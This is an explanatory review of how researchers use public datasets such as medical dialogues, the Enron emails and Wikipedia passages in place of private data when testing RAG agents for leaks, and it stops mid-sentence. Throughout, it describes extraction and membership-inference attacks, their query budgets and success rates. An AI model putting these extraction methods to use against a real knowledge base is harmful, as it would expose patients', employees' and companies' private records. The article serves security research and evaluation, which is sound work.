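# Public datasets as stand-ins for private data in security tests of LLM agents

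## Private knowledge bases, how they leak, and why tests use public data

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) lets a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, answer from documents outside its training data. Software fetches relevant text from a collection of documents, called the knowledge base, and adds it to the model's prompt alongside the user's question. Hospitals, banks and law firms use RAG because they can keep their documents in their own database instead of training a model on them.

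An LLM agent is a system built around a large language model that can also take actions, and searching a knowledge base is one of the most common. Security researchers use the word "agent" loosely. In *SNAPRAG*, a study of how efficiently an attacker can extract the contents of a knowledge base, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) call their five test systems agents, though each one only fetches some text and answers.

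RAG puts private text in the model's prompt. This makes it useful but also risky, because the model's answer can expose that text to whoever asked the question. Researchers want to know how much an agent leaks under attack, but they rarely have private documents to test it with. So they load a public or artificial dataset and treat it as secret. Such a dataset is a stand-in corpus.

### One query, from question to answer

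When a hospital builds an assistant for its staff and patients, most of the work happens before anyone uses it. Software splits the hospital's documents into passages, often about a paragraph long, which many papers call chunks. An embedding model then converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors alongside the text.

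Now a user asks about the common side effects of radiation therapy. The system turns the question into a vector too, compares it with the stored vectors and picks the passages that match most closely. The number of passages it fetches per query is called the top-k, and is usually between 3 and 10 in published tests. The system then puts those passages and the question into one prompt, and the model writes its answer using that prompt and what it learned in training.

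Suppose one of the fetched passages is a patient's treatment note. A basic retriever measures only similarity, so it cannot withhold the note for being private. The model may summarise the note, ignore it, or copy it out, including the patient's name. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) uses this same radiation question to show how an innocent user could end up reading a stranger's details. An attacker tries to make this happen deliberately and repeatedly. Among the early demonstrations, *The Good and The Bad* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that RAG systems leak their private retrieval databases, but also that adding retrieval can reduce leakage of the model's own training data.

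### Who attacks, and what they are after

The obvious attacker is an outsider with access to a public chat window. An attacker can also be an authorised user, such as a nurse or a customer, whose permissions cover only some of the documents. A third kind of attacker can write to the knowledge base, for example by uploading a file or editing a shared page that the system later indexes.

Arzanipour and colleagues classify attackers by what they can access and what they already know. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, while a white-box attacker can also inspect internals such as the stored vectors or the model's parameters. Either kind may start with no knowledge of the data or already have part of it, perhaps from an earlier leak.

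Extraction tests mostly assume the black-box outsider but differ slightly in what the attacker knows at the start. The attacker in Coşğun and colleagues' study does not know the size or even the subject of the knowledge base. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, 2026), which extracts images instead of text, assumes the attacker knows the subject, on the reasonable grounds that a provider usually advertises it.

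The other two attackers fit less well into this kind of test. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 64 attack papers by where the attacker first acts. The attacker plants content in the knowledge base in 42 of them and tries to get protected content out in only 16. Most attackers who plant content want to change the agent's answers rather than leak data.

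Leaks to insiders get too little attention in research on privacy in RAG. Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), reviewed 72 papers and found that most protections against dataset leakage address leaks to end users, while far fewer address employees who see documents beyond their authority. Stand-in data makes this gap hard to close. Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge by a disclosure policy, under which the text may support an answer but the system must not reveal more of it than the policy permits. For example, showing a treatment note to a visitor is a leak, but showing it to the patient's oncologist is not. A public dataset has no such policy, so the tester usually supplies the crudest one, which treats everything as secret from everyone. That policy works for testing leaks to outsiders, but it can't identify when an authorised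 user reads documents beyond their authority.

An extraction attack is a series of queries meant to make the agent output the contents of its knowledge base. The attacker may send only a limited number of queries, called the query budget. Some attackers want particular items, such as phone numbers, while others want as much text as they can get, and testers measure these two outcomes separately.

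To extract a passage, an attacker needs the system to fetch it and the model to repeat it. Coverage is the share of the knowledge base that the attacker's queries cause the system to fetch at least once. Leaked share is the share of the knowledge base that appears in the agent's output, as judged by a stated matching rule. Suppose the hospital's knowledge base holds 1,000 passages, the top-k is 5, and the attacker sends 100 queries. The system then makes 500 fetches, but many are repeats. If it fetches only 300 different passages, coverage is 30%. If the agent reproduces 120 of those passages in its answers, the leaked share is 12%. The other 180 reached the model's prompt, but the attacker never got a recognisable copy.

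Coverage can be far higher than the leaked share. Coşğun and colleagues ran an earlier attack, RAGCrawler, against a knowledge base of 1,000 scientific documents and measured 84.1% coverage with a leaked share of 0.5%. They count a fetch towards coverage only when the query drew a usable answer. The leaked share in this study counts only passages whose wording comes back largely intact, while RAGCrawler gathers information from ordinary answers in the model's own words, so the 0.5% does not mean the knowledge base was nearly safe.

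In membership inference, an attacker tries only to work out from an agent's answers whether a given document is in its knowledge base. This can still do serious harm. If a knowledge base holds the records of patients on one particular treatment, learning that a named person's record is there reveals their diagnosis, even if the agent quotes none of it.

Arzanipour and colleagues define this test as a game. A referee flips a coin and, depending on how it lands, picks a document from inside the knowledge base or from outside it. The attacker sends a query, sees the answer and the chosen document, and guesses which way the coin fell. Blind guessing wins half the time. The system protects membership if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better, that is, if

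|Pr[correct guess] − 1/2| ≤ δ

for some negligible δ. In practice a tester plays the game by splitting a public collection. *E-MIA* (2026), for instance, describes a random split in which 60% of the documents go into the knowledge base and the other 40% stay out. The attacker has something to work with because the answers differ. According to *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, a system tends to answer more accurately and more consistently when the document in question is there to fetch. It may not take many queries to notice, either: the attack in *Five Queries Are Enough* (2026) performs strongly on about the budget its title promises.

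### Why testers seldom use real records

A hospital's actual records would make the most convincing test, but the first obstacle is the law. European data protection law puts health data in a special category that organisations may process only on listed grounds, such as explicit consent, and a patient's consent to treatment does not cover a researcher attacking their files. In the United States, a hospital may share records for research with names and other direct identifiers removed, but only under an agreement in which the recipient promises not to identify anyone or pass the data on beyond the agreed terms. An extraction test is hard to reconcile with those promises because it sends passages to the target model (the model inside the agent under test), which may run on another company's servers, and a successful attack outputs the record itself.

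Company documents raise a similar problem. Bodea and colleagues distinguish private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, which parties share on the understanding that it stays secret. For confidential information, the business partner would have to agree, and it is not obvious why they would.

Publication makes these problems worse. Researchers need to show readers what leaked and release their outputs so that others can check the scoring. If the records were real, a successful experiment would produce private data that the researchers could not publish. Even a list of correct membership guesses would disclose something about each person on it.

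Several papers explicitly give ethics as their reason for using public data. Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) cite "ethical considerations" for simulating private data with public datasets in *ALDEN*, an extraction study covering medical, email and financial data. They also mask personal details and say they did not probe production systems without authorisation. Coşğun and colleagues kept their experiments on locally hosted systems filled with public data, and attacked no commercial service or private user data. The membership tests in *Five Queries Are Enough* use only public collections that contain no personally identifiable information, in what the paper calls a "safe, reproducible environment".

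Reproducibility is a separate reason to use public data, and probably the one that would still hold if every hospital consented to the use of its data. Other researchers have to be able to run the test again, and they cannot do that on a corpus they are not allowed to see. Public data does not guarantee reproducibility, though. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, found that earlier studies had used different versions of nominally the same dataset, some the original and some a sample. The studies also differed in their embedding models, how they split documents and their metrics, so nobody could properly compare the results. With public data, a later team can still compare the methods under the same conditions, as Qi and colleagues did.

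Public data is convenient, but relying on it has drawbacks. Bodea and colleagues found very few tests on live RAG systems. They also note that many of the datasets in use were built for other purposes, and that the field lacks benchmark datasets made for privacy.

### From the public dataset to the private one

Using public data in these tests depends on one inference. A tester shows that an agent leaks a public dataset under attack, and concludes that it would also leak the confidential corpus the dataset stands in for.

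There is a decent case for using public data in place of private data in these tests. The retriever compares vectors and the model continues a prompt, and neither operation depends directly on whether the text is legally confidential. Whatever leads a model to copy an encyclopedia paragraph out of its prompt will plausibly lead it to copy a hospital discharge summary too. This reasoning suggests that private data is likely to leak, but not how large the leak would be. It also depends on some conditions, and when they fail, the test can overstate or understate the danger.

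To stand in for private data, a public dataset has to resemble it in content, size and structure. The radiology images in Jica and colleagues' "medical assistant" come from open-access literature rather than patient records. Authors pick such images because they show something worth publishing, whereas a hospital archive presumably holds thousands of routine scans that look much alike. An attacker searching that archive by similarity would face a rather different problem.

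Content makes a measurable difference to leakage, even between similar datasets. Two of the systems that Coşğun and colleagues tested had the same model, embedding model, top-k, number of passages and query budget. One held papers on COVID-19, and the other held scientific papers from a different collection. The leaked share for their own attack was 92.1% on the COVID-19 papers and 96.9% on the other collection, while the share for a rival attack, RAGThief, fell from 84.0% to 77.0%. Some of that may be noise, but the two attacks' results moved in opposite directions, and both datasets are very different from a hospital ward's notes.

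A fixed number of queries can reach a smaller share of a larger knowledge base. With a top-k of 10, the 1,000 queries in that comparison allow up to 10,000 fetches, enough to retrieve every passage in a 1,000-passage knowledge base ten times, but at most 1% of a knowledge base with a million passages. On structure, Qi and colleagues found that extraction is sensitive to the format of the stored knowledge, which might be whole documents, shorter segments, or a graph of linked facts.

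The test also requires that neither model was trained on D. If the target model can recite a passage from its training data, that passage may appear in an answer without having come from the knowledge base. If the attacker model, which writes the attacker's queries, was trained on D, it can write better-aimed queries than it could for unfamiliar private files. This requirement conflicts with the reason for choosing D, because a dataset that anyone can download may well be in the training data (the problem of contamination).

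Finally, for test results to carry over, the deployed system has to resemble the test system. When Coşğun and colleagues added a second model to screen prompts and answers for unsafe content, the share of content leaked by their attack fell from 68.5% to 50.7% on a system holding Wikipedia passages, but only from 96.9% to 96.3% on one holding scientific papers. The stored text seems to be part of the reason for the difference, since the filter flagged different subjects on different systems. Real deployments may also add access controls, query limits, or agents that search several times before answering, and Bodea and colleagues found little research on how such designs change the risk.

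The model is usually different too. Coşğun and colleagues ran their attacks on small open models with at most 8 billion parameters. They then estimated what the same traffic would cost at the listed prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 models, but they note that this estimate does not establish how well the attack would extract data from those models.

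## Choosing a public dataset

A leak can do harm in at least three ways. It can expose private facts about people, such as a diagnosis or a phone number. It can give away text that its owner spent money to write or collect, such as a manufacturer's repair manuals, even if it mentions nobody. Or it can reveal only that a particular document is in the knowledge base, which is the goal of membership inference.

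These harms call for different stand-in datasets. Measuring leaks of private facts requires text about people. Measuring the theft of proprietary text requires a collection that an owner would want to protect as a whole, whether or not it mentions people. Membership tests work with almost any documents, provided the tester can load some and hold others back. A dataset's subject is a poor guide to which harm a test can measure, though testers often describe datasets by subject and let any medical text stand in for a hospital's files.

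### The datasets in use

Researchers and hobbyists made nearly all of these datasets for other purposes, such as training chatbots or comparing search engines.

| Dataset | Origin and release | Size | Stands in for | Personal details | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic-100k, also called ChatDoctor | Patients' questions and doctors' replies from a consultation website; 2023 | About 112,000 dialogues | Patient records | Symptoms, ages and medical histories | Names, record numbers, links between visits |
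| Enron emails | Employees' mailboxes, which a US regulator published in 2003; current version 2015 | About 517,000 messages | Company correspondence | Names, phone numbers, private conversations | Attachments, anything recent |
| Mini-Wikipedia | Short passages from Wikipedia articles | About 3,200 passages | A general company knowledge base | Facts about public figures | Secrets of any kind |
| BioASQ | Experts' questions with research abstracts that answer them; yearly since 2013 | About 40,000 passages in a small version for RAG | A medical or research library | Almost none | Patients |
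| NFCorpus | Health questions with research abstracts; 2016 | About 3,500 documents | Medical files | Almost none | Patients |
| SciFact | Scientific claims with research abstracts; 2020 | About 5,000 abstracts | Unpublished research | Almost none | Unpublished results |
| FiQA | Posts about investment and personal finance; 2018 | About 58,000 posts | A bank's or adviser's files | Whatever posters mentioned about their own money | Accounts, client names |
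| HarryPotterQA | A question-and-answer set based on the novels; 2023 | About 26,000 entries | Copyrighted or proprietary text | Fictional characters only | Obscurity |
| Pokémon | Encyclopaedic entries about the game creatures; 2023 | About 1,300 entries | A specialist reference work | None | People, scale |

The sizes for HealthCareMagic, Enron, Harry Potter and Pokémon come from Qi and colleagues' benchmark, and the size for NFCorpus comes from *E-MIA*. Other tests use other versions of these datasets. Qi and colleagues list four earlier attack papers that used HealthCareMagic, each in a different way. Zeng and colleagues' 2024 study used 200,000 records, about twice as many as the dataset's makers describe. Another paper used the full 100,000-record version, a third drew a sample of 1,000, and the fourth cut the text into fixed-length passages.

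The dataset's name varies too. Some papers call it ChatDoctor, which is the name of a chatbot trained on HealthCareMagic, and Lyu and colleagues call it HealthcareMagic-101. The "100k" label is approximate, since the full set in Qi and colleagues' benchmark has about 112,000 records. Anyone comparing two leak rates "on HealthCareMagic" should check how many records each team used and where they downloaded them.

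Some "medical" datasets contain personal health information, while others contain only published research. In HealthCareMagic, people describe their own health problems to a doctor. NFCorpus and BioASQ hold research abstracts, which report on groups of patients without naming anyone. Testing whether an agent leaks these abstracts may be adequate for a drug company's research archive, but the abstracts contain none of the facts that make a patient's file private.

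### Where the medical dialogues came from

To train a medical chatbot, Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatDoctor*, collected about 100,000 real conversations from HealthCareMagic, a website where patients ask doctors questions. They chose real conversations because they expected artificially generated ones to lack variety. They gathered roughly 10,000 more from a similar site, iCliniq, to test the chatbot.

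They then cleaned the HealthCareMagic text. They used software to drop conversations that were too short, and removed replies with errors by hand. They also erased any information identifying the doctor or the patient, and corrected the grammar with a program. They put both datasets online for anyone to download.

In describing how they collected the data, Li and colleagues do not mention asking the patients or the doctors for consent. He, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *MedDialog*, had earlier crawled 257,454 English consultations, dating from 2008 to 2020, from the same two websites and released them publicly. They note that privacy concerns make such conversations very difficult to obtain, but do not mention consent or removing identifying details. The two datasets probably share many consultations. If so, a detail that Li and colleagues erased may still be in the MedDialog copy.

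The terms of use are also unclear. The ChatDoctor article has a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the article with credit, but that does not establish how the patients' messages it describes may be used.

This history weakens the ethical argument for using public data, at least for this dataset. A tester who uses HealthCareMagic doesn't have to break into a hospital's files, but the text still comes from real people who wanted medical advice. One consultation that He and colleagues print as an example includes the patient's age, symptoms and blood results, and her remark that she could not see a doctor in person during lockdown. It doesn't name her, but someone who knew her might recognise her. Researchers who publish the output of a successful attack on such text republish what these patients wrote.

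The cleaning also limits what the test can show. Real patients misspell words and leave out details, and hospital notes are full of abbreviations, whereas a grammar checker has tidied these dialogues. More importantly, with the identities removed, a leaked dialogue reveals an illness but not who has it, and nobody can link two consultations by the same patient. A hospital file might hold twenty entries about one person, and an attacker who extracted six of them could piece together a medical history. Tests on HealthCareMagic can't measure that risk.

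Counts of leaked personal details are harder to interpret on HealthCareMagic than on the Enron emails. Lyu and colleagues count items such as phone numbers and email addresses in an agent's answers on both datasets. On the emails, their attack obtained 563 personal items in 250 queries from a system running a small Llama 2 model, and 86.4% of the queries leaked at least one. HealthCareMagic's makers say they erased everything that identified anyone, so it is less clear what a count there measures. The cleaning may have missed some details, the counting software may have matched harmless text, or the model may have invented the items. To find out, a tester would have to look up each item in the stored passage.

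### Where the Enron emails came from

Enron was a Texas energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. In 2003, while investigating whether Enron had manipulated energy markets in the western states, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission put the mailboxes of about 150 employees online, most of them senior managers. The employees had written to colleagues, customers, friends and family, and neither they nor the people who wrote to them had agreed to publication.

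Bryan Klimt and Yiming Yang introduced the Enron emails to machine-learning research in 2004, as a dataset for training software to sort messages. Carnegie Mellon University hosts the copy that most researchers use. It omits attachments and some messages that affected employees asked to have deleted. The current version dates from 2015. Anyone can download it without signing an agreement, although the download page includes a request that users be sensitive to the privacy of the people involved.

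Of the datasets in the table, Enron is the best stand-in for private facts about people. Real names appear next to real phone numbers, and the writers discuss contracts, colleagues and their own lives. Nobody rewrote the text to make it safe. If an agent outputs one of these messages, the leak has most of the features that would make it harmful in a working company, except that the message has been public for over twenty years.

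The Enron emails could also help test for leaks to insiders, which most public datasets cannot support because they come without access rules. Each message lists its sender and recipients, who have already seen it. A tester could give the agent a user identity, allow that user the messages they sent or received, and count the disclosure of any other message as a leak. This would be only a rough substitute for a company's access rules, since a manager may be entitled to read messages addressed to someone else.

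The dataset's main weakness is that it covers only one company over a few years around 2000, before staff moved many of their conversations to chat programs. Without the attachments, it also lacks many of the spreadsheets and draft contracts that a firm would most want to protect. Email replies often quote the message before them, so an attacker who extracts the last message in a thread may get the whole conversation, while a score that counts messages records only one leak.

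### Text that is valuable but not personal

Many companies would worry more about a competitor copying their entire knowledge base than about a leaked phone number. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) start from this concern in *LeakDojo*, describing the knowledge base as a costly asset that takes expert effort to build. Their framework runs six extraction attacks against systems built on fourteen language models. In these attacks, the attacker tries to obtain as many different passages as possible.

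Zhang and colleagues use SciFact for science, NFCorpus for medicine, Enron for corporate data and FiQA for finance, and argue that this range keeps their assessment from being specific to one area. The datasets cover several subjects but fewer kinds of secret, since only Enron consists of private communication. The other three are reasonable stand-ins for a specialist library that a company has assembled at some expense, which doesn't have to contain personal details. They would be poor stand-ins for patient files or bank statements.

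Copyrighted fiction can also stand in for proprietary text. Qi and colleagues include Harry Potter as copyrighted text and Pokémon as encyclopaedic content. In their formal definition of a knowledge base, they give "proprietary product documents" as one example and cite HarryPotterQA for it. The substitution makes some sense because the owners of both kinds of text have a commercial reason to stop people copying it.

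A novel and a product manual differ in what the owner wants to protect. Copyright mainly covers a novel's wording, so looking for copied sentences is a suitable test for a publisher. A manufacturer wants to protect the information in its manual, and a competitor could use a good paraphrase just as well. A tester who counts sentences copied from Harry Potter therefore learns little about the manufacturer's risk. Harry Potter is also widely quoted online, so a model may already know parts of it, whereas it is unlikely to have seen a confidential manual.

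### Testing only for a document's presence

Membership tests place the fewest requirements on a dataset's content. *E-MIA*, which asks an agent exam-style questions about a document and grades the answers, removes duplicates and very short documents before splitting each collection into documents inside and outside the knowledge base. It then tests 1,000 documents from each group. Duplicates would spoil the result because a document outside the knowledge base might have a copy inside it.

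Published abstracts are convenient stand-ins for private data, and the attack's accuracy on them was at least 97.7% with every model and dataset in the main comparison. This may be partly because the exam questions depend on details that are hard to guess, such as exact numbers, technical terms, definitions and titles, and research abstracts contain many of these. A patient's message about a sore throat has far fewer and resembles thousands of other messages, so it would be harder to write a question that only this message could answer. An archive of routine notes might therefore be harder to attack than NFCorpus.

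The choice of dataset also affects how much harm a correct guess would do. Learning that a published abstract is in an index harms nobody, unlike learning that a named patient's record is there. A membership test on HealthCareMagic cannot fully represent that harm either, because the dialogues are no longer linked to named patients. The experiment measures only how reliably an attacker can detect a document, so the tester has to argue separately that detection would be harmful.

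### What researchers choose in practice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted datasets in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a systematic survey of what papers about protecting RAG systems measure. Their search covered the preprint server arXiv, the research catalogue OpenAlex and the ACL Anthology, a collection of papers on language processing, up to 17 July 2026. It returned 11,972 results, or 8,978 without duplicates. They used titles and abstracts to narrow these to 925 candidates and obtained the full text of 824.

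Two trained annotators, from a group of 32, read each of the 824 papers, and a third person settled disagreements. A paper qualified only if it changed some part of a RAG system to protect it or trace its sources, and reported a measured result. Papers that only presented attacks were excluded. The team found 112 qualifying papers, then checked a sample of 1,200 records it had rejected earlier and found six more, for a total of 118. From that sample, it estimated that the rejected records held about 27 qualifying papers in all, though the uncertainty is very wide. The coding of the included papers looks dependable, since the two annotators agreed on the main thing each paper measured in about 90% of cases.

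Of the 118 papers, 112 name a dataset, and together they use 278 different datasets. The most common are Natural Questions (35 papers), HotpotQA (31) and MS MARCO (28). All three come from research on question answering. The first two pair questions with Wikipedia text, and MS MARCO pairs search-engine queries with web passages. Datasets with sensitive content are much rarer. Enron appears in 12 papers, HealthCareMagic in six and ChatDoctor in five. The last two may well be the same dialogues under different names, but even together they appear in at most 11 papers.

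The counts cover every kind of protection, so they don't show that most leakage tests use Wikipedia. Of the 118 papers, 47 mainly deal with problems such as planted false documents, hijacked instructions or wrongly credited sources. A researcher testing whether an agent still answers correctly after someone has planted a false document needs questions with known answers, which Natural Questions supplies. Only 21 papers mainly measure whether protected content gets out, either in the agent's answers or through another route such as the stored vectors.

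Attack papers, which the survey leaves out, seem to use a different mix of datasets. All four that Qi and colleagues compare used HealthCareMagic. Two also used Enron, two used Harry Potter and one used Pokémon, while none used Natural Questions. This is a small sample, but it suggests that researchers who attack RAG systems choose sensitive text more often than those who defend them. This matters because a defence needs testing on the kind of text it will have to protect.

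Research on copyright shows a different mismatch. Liu and colleagues classed 15 of the papers as directly about copyright or ownership. These papers may use text that stands in for an author's work, but 11 of them mainly measure whether an owner can detect that a system has used their documents. None mainly measures whether the agent's answers reproduce protected wording.

### Why a low leak rate may reflect the text

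Liu and colleagues warn that a low leak rate on encyclopaedia or web text may show only that the text was harmless. Suppose a tester counts leaked phone numbers, and an undefended agent outputs 200 passages from its knowledge base. If one passage in 100 contains a phone number, the agent will leak about two on average. A defence that reduces this to zero may have worked, or the attacker may have missed those two passages by chance. If half the passages contain a phone number, the undefended agent will leak about 100, and a fall to five would be hard to explain by chance.

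The text used in a test can make a large difference to the results. Liu and colleagues report results from one of the 118 papers, in which Zhu and colleagues tested a defence that anonymises names and other identifying details. The defence reduced the leak rate from 0.23 to 0.17 on ChatDoctor, a set of medical dialogues, and from 0.63 to 0.33 on EnronQA, a question-answering dataset built on the Enron emails. It removed about half of the leakage on the emails and only about a quarter on the dialogues, but the emails still leaked more with the defence than the dialogues did without it. Comparing only the final rates would therefore wrongly suggest that the defence worked better on the dialogues.

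The remedy is to measure the undefended system on the same text, even when that text is sensitive. Liu and colleagues describe an experiment on clinical notes in which an attacker tried to reconstruct text from stored vectors. Even without a defence, the reconstruction scored only 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the attacker's software handled medical language poorly, so any defence tested on those notes would have looked excellent.

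Harmless text can also make a system look worse than it is, because some models appear to copy private-looking text less readily. Zhang and colleagues counted an attack query as successful if it made an agent reproduce more than about half of a fetched passage. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the target model, Zeng and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85.0% of queries when the knowledge base was FiQA, a set of finance posts, but only 31.7% when it was Enron emails. Another attack succeeded on 97.5% of queries with FiQA and 47.5% with Enron. The emails' private appearance may explain the gap, but they also differ from the finance posts in length and layout, and the experiment does not separate these explanations. One attack on Gemini 3 Flash showed almost no gap, succeeding on at least 98.5% of queries on all four datasets.

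Some defences depend on what the text contains. A filter that removes phone numbers will find none in a Pokémon encyclopaedia. An instruction not to reveal private information may also have no effect there, since nothing in the text marks it as private. A tester who tried these defences only on harmless text could wrongly conclude that they were useless. Wikipedia causes the opposite problem because it is full of names and dates of birth, which look like private data. A filter will remove them and a careless scoring method will count them as leaks, although anyone can look them up.

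Cost can also push testers towards harmless text. Qi and colleagues tested a defence called SAGE, which rewrites the whole knowledge base in advance, keeping the meaning of the stored passages but changing their wording. It reduced copying more than the other defences they compared it with, but they ran it only on Harry Potter and Pokémon text. Rewriting all the Enron emails would have cost an estimated $6,097 and taken more than ten days, compared with $1.60 and about two hours for Pokémon. Their benchmark therefore shows that SAGE reduces copying of harmless text, but not whether it would remove private details such as a diagnosis. According to Liu and colleagues, SAGE's developers counted leaked personal details in their own tests and reduced the number to zero, but the benchmark provides no independent check of that result. A sample of the emails would have been affordable, since rewriting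 1,000 of them at the same price per message would cost about $12.

### When encyclopaedic text is good enough

Wikipedia is still a reasonable choice when a tester wants to know only whether a model will copy text out of its prompt, since the text does not have to be secret for that test.

Zhang and colleagues provide some support for studying copying on its own. They measure how many different passages an attack makes the system fetch, as a share of the most its queries could have fetched, and how often a query triggers copying. Multiplying the two gives a close estimate of the total leak. When Zeng and colleagues' attack ran against Gemini 3 Flash on SciFact, the figures were 37.7% and 99.0%. Their product is 37.3%, which matches the share that leaked. The subject and variety of the documents strongly affect which passages the system fetches, but a tester doesn't need a realistic hospital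 archive to study whether the model repeats a passage already in its prompt.

Encyclopaedic text also has practical advantages. Researchers can publish every answer without exposing anyone's private data. Question-answering datasets come with correct answers, so researchers can use the same experiment to check whether a defence has made the agent less useful. With a small, clean collection, comparing many models takes little effort or computation.

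However, the conclusion can be no broader than the question tested. The o4-mini results show that the same model and attack can produce very different rates of copying on different text, so a rate from Wikipedia may not hold for emails. The tester also has to check that the model is copying the passage and not reciting it from training, which is a particular risk with Wikipedia. If recitation is ruled out and the agent still copies encyclopaedia articles freely, nothing in the system prevents copying in general. Any protection for a patient's file would have to come from the model or a filter recognising that the file is private, and a tester can examine that only with text that looks private.

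## Building the knowledge base: cover story, sampling and size

To make a public dataset stand in for a private knowledge base, the tester has to specify whose documents it represents and what in them would be secret, then decide how many passages to load and which ones. Papers often describe these choices only in an appendix, although the number of passages alone can change the leaked share more than a better attack would.

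In *Pirates of the RAG*, posted as a preprint in December 2024 and published at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2025, Di Maio, Cosci and colleagues explain their choices in enough detail to work through. The models they used are now dated. The agents ran on open models from 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters, and the attacker model had only 1 billion. Coşğun and colleagues reused parts of the design in 2026. They rebuilt two of the three agents, and every knowledge base they attacked again held 1,000 documents.

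### Three agents and their cover stories

One agent is a chatbot that uses patients' symptoms to suggest conditions they may have. In the cover story, its knowledge base holds medical records and past conversations between patients and doctors. Di Maio and colleagues filled it with ChatDoctor dialogues, which they call HealthcareMagic in the conference version of the paper.

Another agent is a tutor that uses Mini-Wikipedia to answer children's questions about subjects such as history and geography. In the cover story, private details about historical monuments got into the collection because nobody screened it properly.

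The remaining agent is a chemistry and medicine research assistant that supposedly holds confidential procedures for synthesising compounds. Its passages come from Mini-BioASQ, a collection of published research abstracts.

Only the patient chatbot's text resembles its cover story, because real patients wrote to real doctors, although the dialogues have been public for years. The data for the tutor and the research assistant is secret only in their cover stories. The tutor's Wikipedia articles contain no private details about monuments, and the research assistant's published abstracts are not confidential syntheses, so even a successful attack on either agent could not have obtained a secret.

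The stories did not reach the models either. The preprint's appendix gives each agent's standing instructions. The patient chatbot's instructions describe the passages as earlier diagnoses of other patients, but do not ask the model to keep them confidential. The tutor and the research assistant received nearly identical instructions to answer questions from the supplied text, with no mention of children, chemistry or secrets, so Di Maio and colleagues could have swapped these two stories without changing the results.

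A cover story affects a test only when the tester builds it into the system, for example by telling the model which material is confidential and loading some material that fits the description. Failing to do this does no harm in a test of copying alone, but it matters a great deal if someone cites the result as evidence about a chemical company's trade secrets.

### Which 1,000 passages

Each agent's knowledge base holds 1,000 passages, which is about a third of Mini-Wikipedia, a fortieth of Mini-BioASQ and less than a hundredth of the medical dialogues. Di Maio and colleagues avoided plain random sampling because they worried it might take many passages from the same cluster of similar texts and make the attack too easy.

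For the patient chatbot, the researchers used software to find the diseases and symptoms in each dialogue and match them to a standard catalogue of medical terms. They merged concepts with nearly the same meaning, counted how often each occurred, and sampled dialogues in proportion to those counts. A condition that accounts for 5% of the full dataset therefore accounts for about 5% of the sample, or 50 dialogues.

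The other two collections cover too many subjects for a medical catalogue, so the researchers converted every passage into a vector and ran a clustering algorithm. The algorithm groups passages whose vectors are close together and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. The researchers sampled grouped and ungrouped passages in their original proportions. They drew the ungrouped ones at random and took the grouped passages one at a time, starting with the largest clusters, until they had enough.

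This method preserves the range of subjects but probably reduces the number of near-duplicates. If a cluster consists of twelve versions of one document, taking passages from it one at a time will usually leave out most of the versions.

A plain random draw would also have left few near-duplicates, because the sample is so small. Each passage in Mini-BioASQ has a 1-in-40 chance of entering a random sample of 1,000, so two nearly identical passages will both enter it only about once in 1,600 draws. For two similar medical dialogues, the figure is about once in 12,500.

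Checking that a sample covers the right subjects will not reveal this problem. *Connect the Dots* (2026), which introduced the RAGCrawler attack, uses random samples of 1,000 documents from collections of between 5,400 and 171,300, after removing duplicates. Its statistical tests confirmed that each sample had the same spread of meanings as the full collection. But a sample can pass such tests and still contain documents that are much further apart in meaning, because random sampling leaves out most of each document's closest neighbours.

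*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on an artificial company archive of 511,962 documents, using samples that ranged from 5,000 documents to the full archive. As the samples grew, each document's ten nearest neighbours became more similar to it, and searches found a smaller share of the relevant documents.

A tester who wants to keep near-duplicates can sample whole groups instead of single passages, such as every message in an email thread or all the notes on one patient. This works for the Enron emails, which are organized by mailbox, but not for HealthCareMagic, where the consultations aren't linked to each other.

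### What the attack obtained

The black-box attacker in the Pirates study tries to extract as much text as possible. The attack chooses new subjects based on what earlier answers revealed, and stops automatically once it keeps getting text it already has. Di Maio and colleagues ran it with a limit of 300 attacks, to compare it with rival methods, and again with no limit. They counted a passage as leaked if enough of its wording appeared in the output, measured by ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score.

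| Agent | Top-k | Leaked share after 300 attacks | Attacks in the run without a limit | Leaked share at the end | Fetches per stored passage | Most the longer run could leak from a million passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient chatbot | 5 | 56.2% | 4,305 | 95.8% | 21.5 | 2.2% |
| Children's tutor | 5 | 20.1% | 9,805 | 78.8% | 49.0 | 4.9% |
| Research assistant | 3 | 27.4% | 8,155 | 88.8% | 24.5 | 2.4% |

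The last two columns are simple arithmetic from the study's figures, counting one query per attack.

After 300 attacks, the patient chatbot had leaked 56.2% of its medical dialogues, and the tutor had leaked 20.1% of its encyclopaedia passages. The experiment cannot show that the type of text caused this almost threefold difference, because the agents also ran on different target models and embedding models. The system had fetched 34.5% of the tutor's passages, but the tutor's model often returned nothing the attacker could use. For the patient chatbot, the system had fetched 56.3% of the passages, and nearly all of them leaked.

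An attack in this study could involve up to four queries, because the attacker tried again if a query returned no stored text. The 300 attacks on each system took 303 queries for the patient chatbot, 492 for the research assistant and 716 for the tutor. In 137 of the attacks on the tutor, all four queries failed.

A service that cut users off after 300 queries would therefore have stopped the attacker after about 125 attacks on the tutor. Anyone comparing these results with a study that counts single queries, such as the one by Coşğun and colleagues, has to convert the figures first.

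### The same budget on a larger archive

With a top-k of 5, 300 queries make 1,500 fetches. That is enough to fetch each of 1,000 passages once and half of them a second time. An attacker can't direct the fetches that neatly, so a fairer yardstick is a retriever that picks passages at random. If a knowledge base holds N passages and each query fetches k of them at random, then after Q queries the expected coverage is

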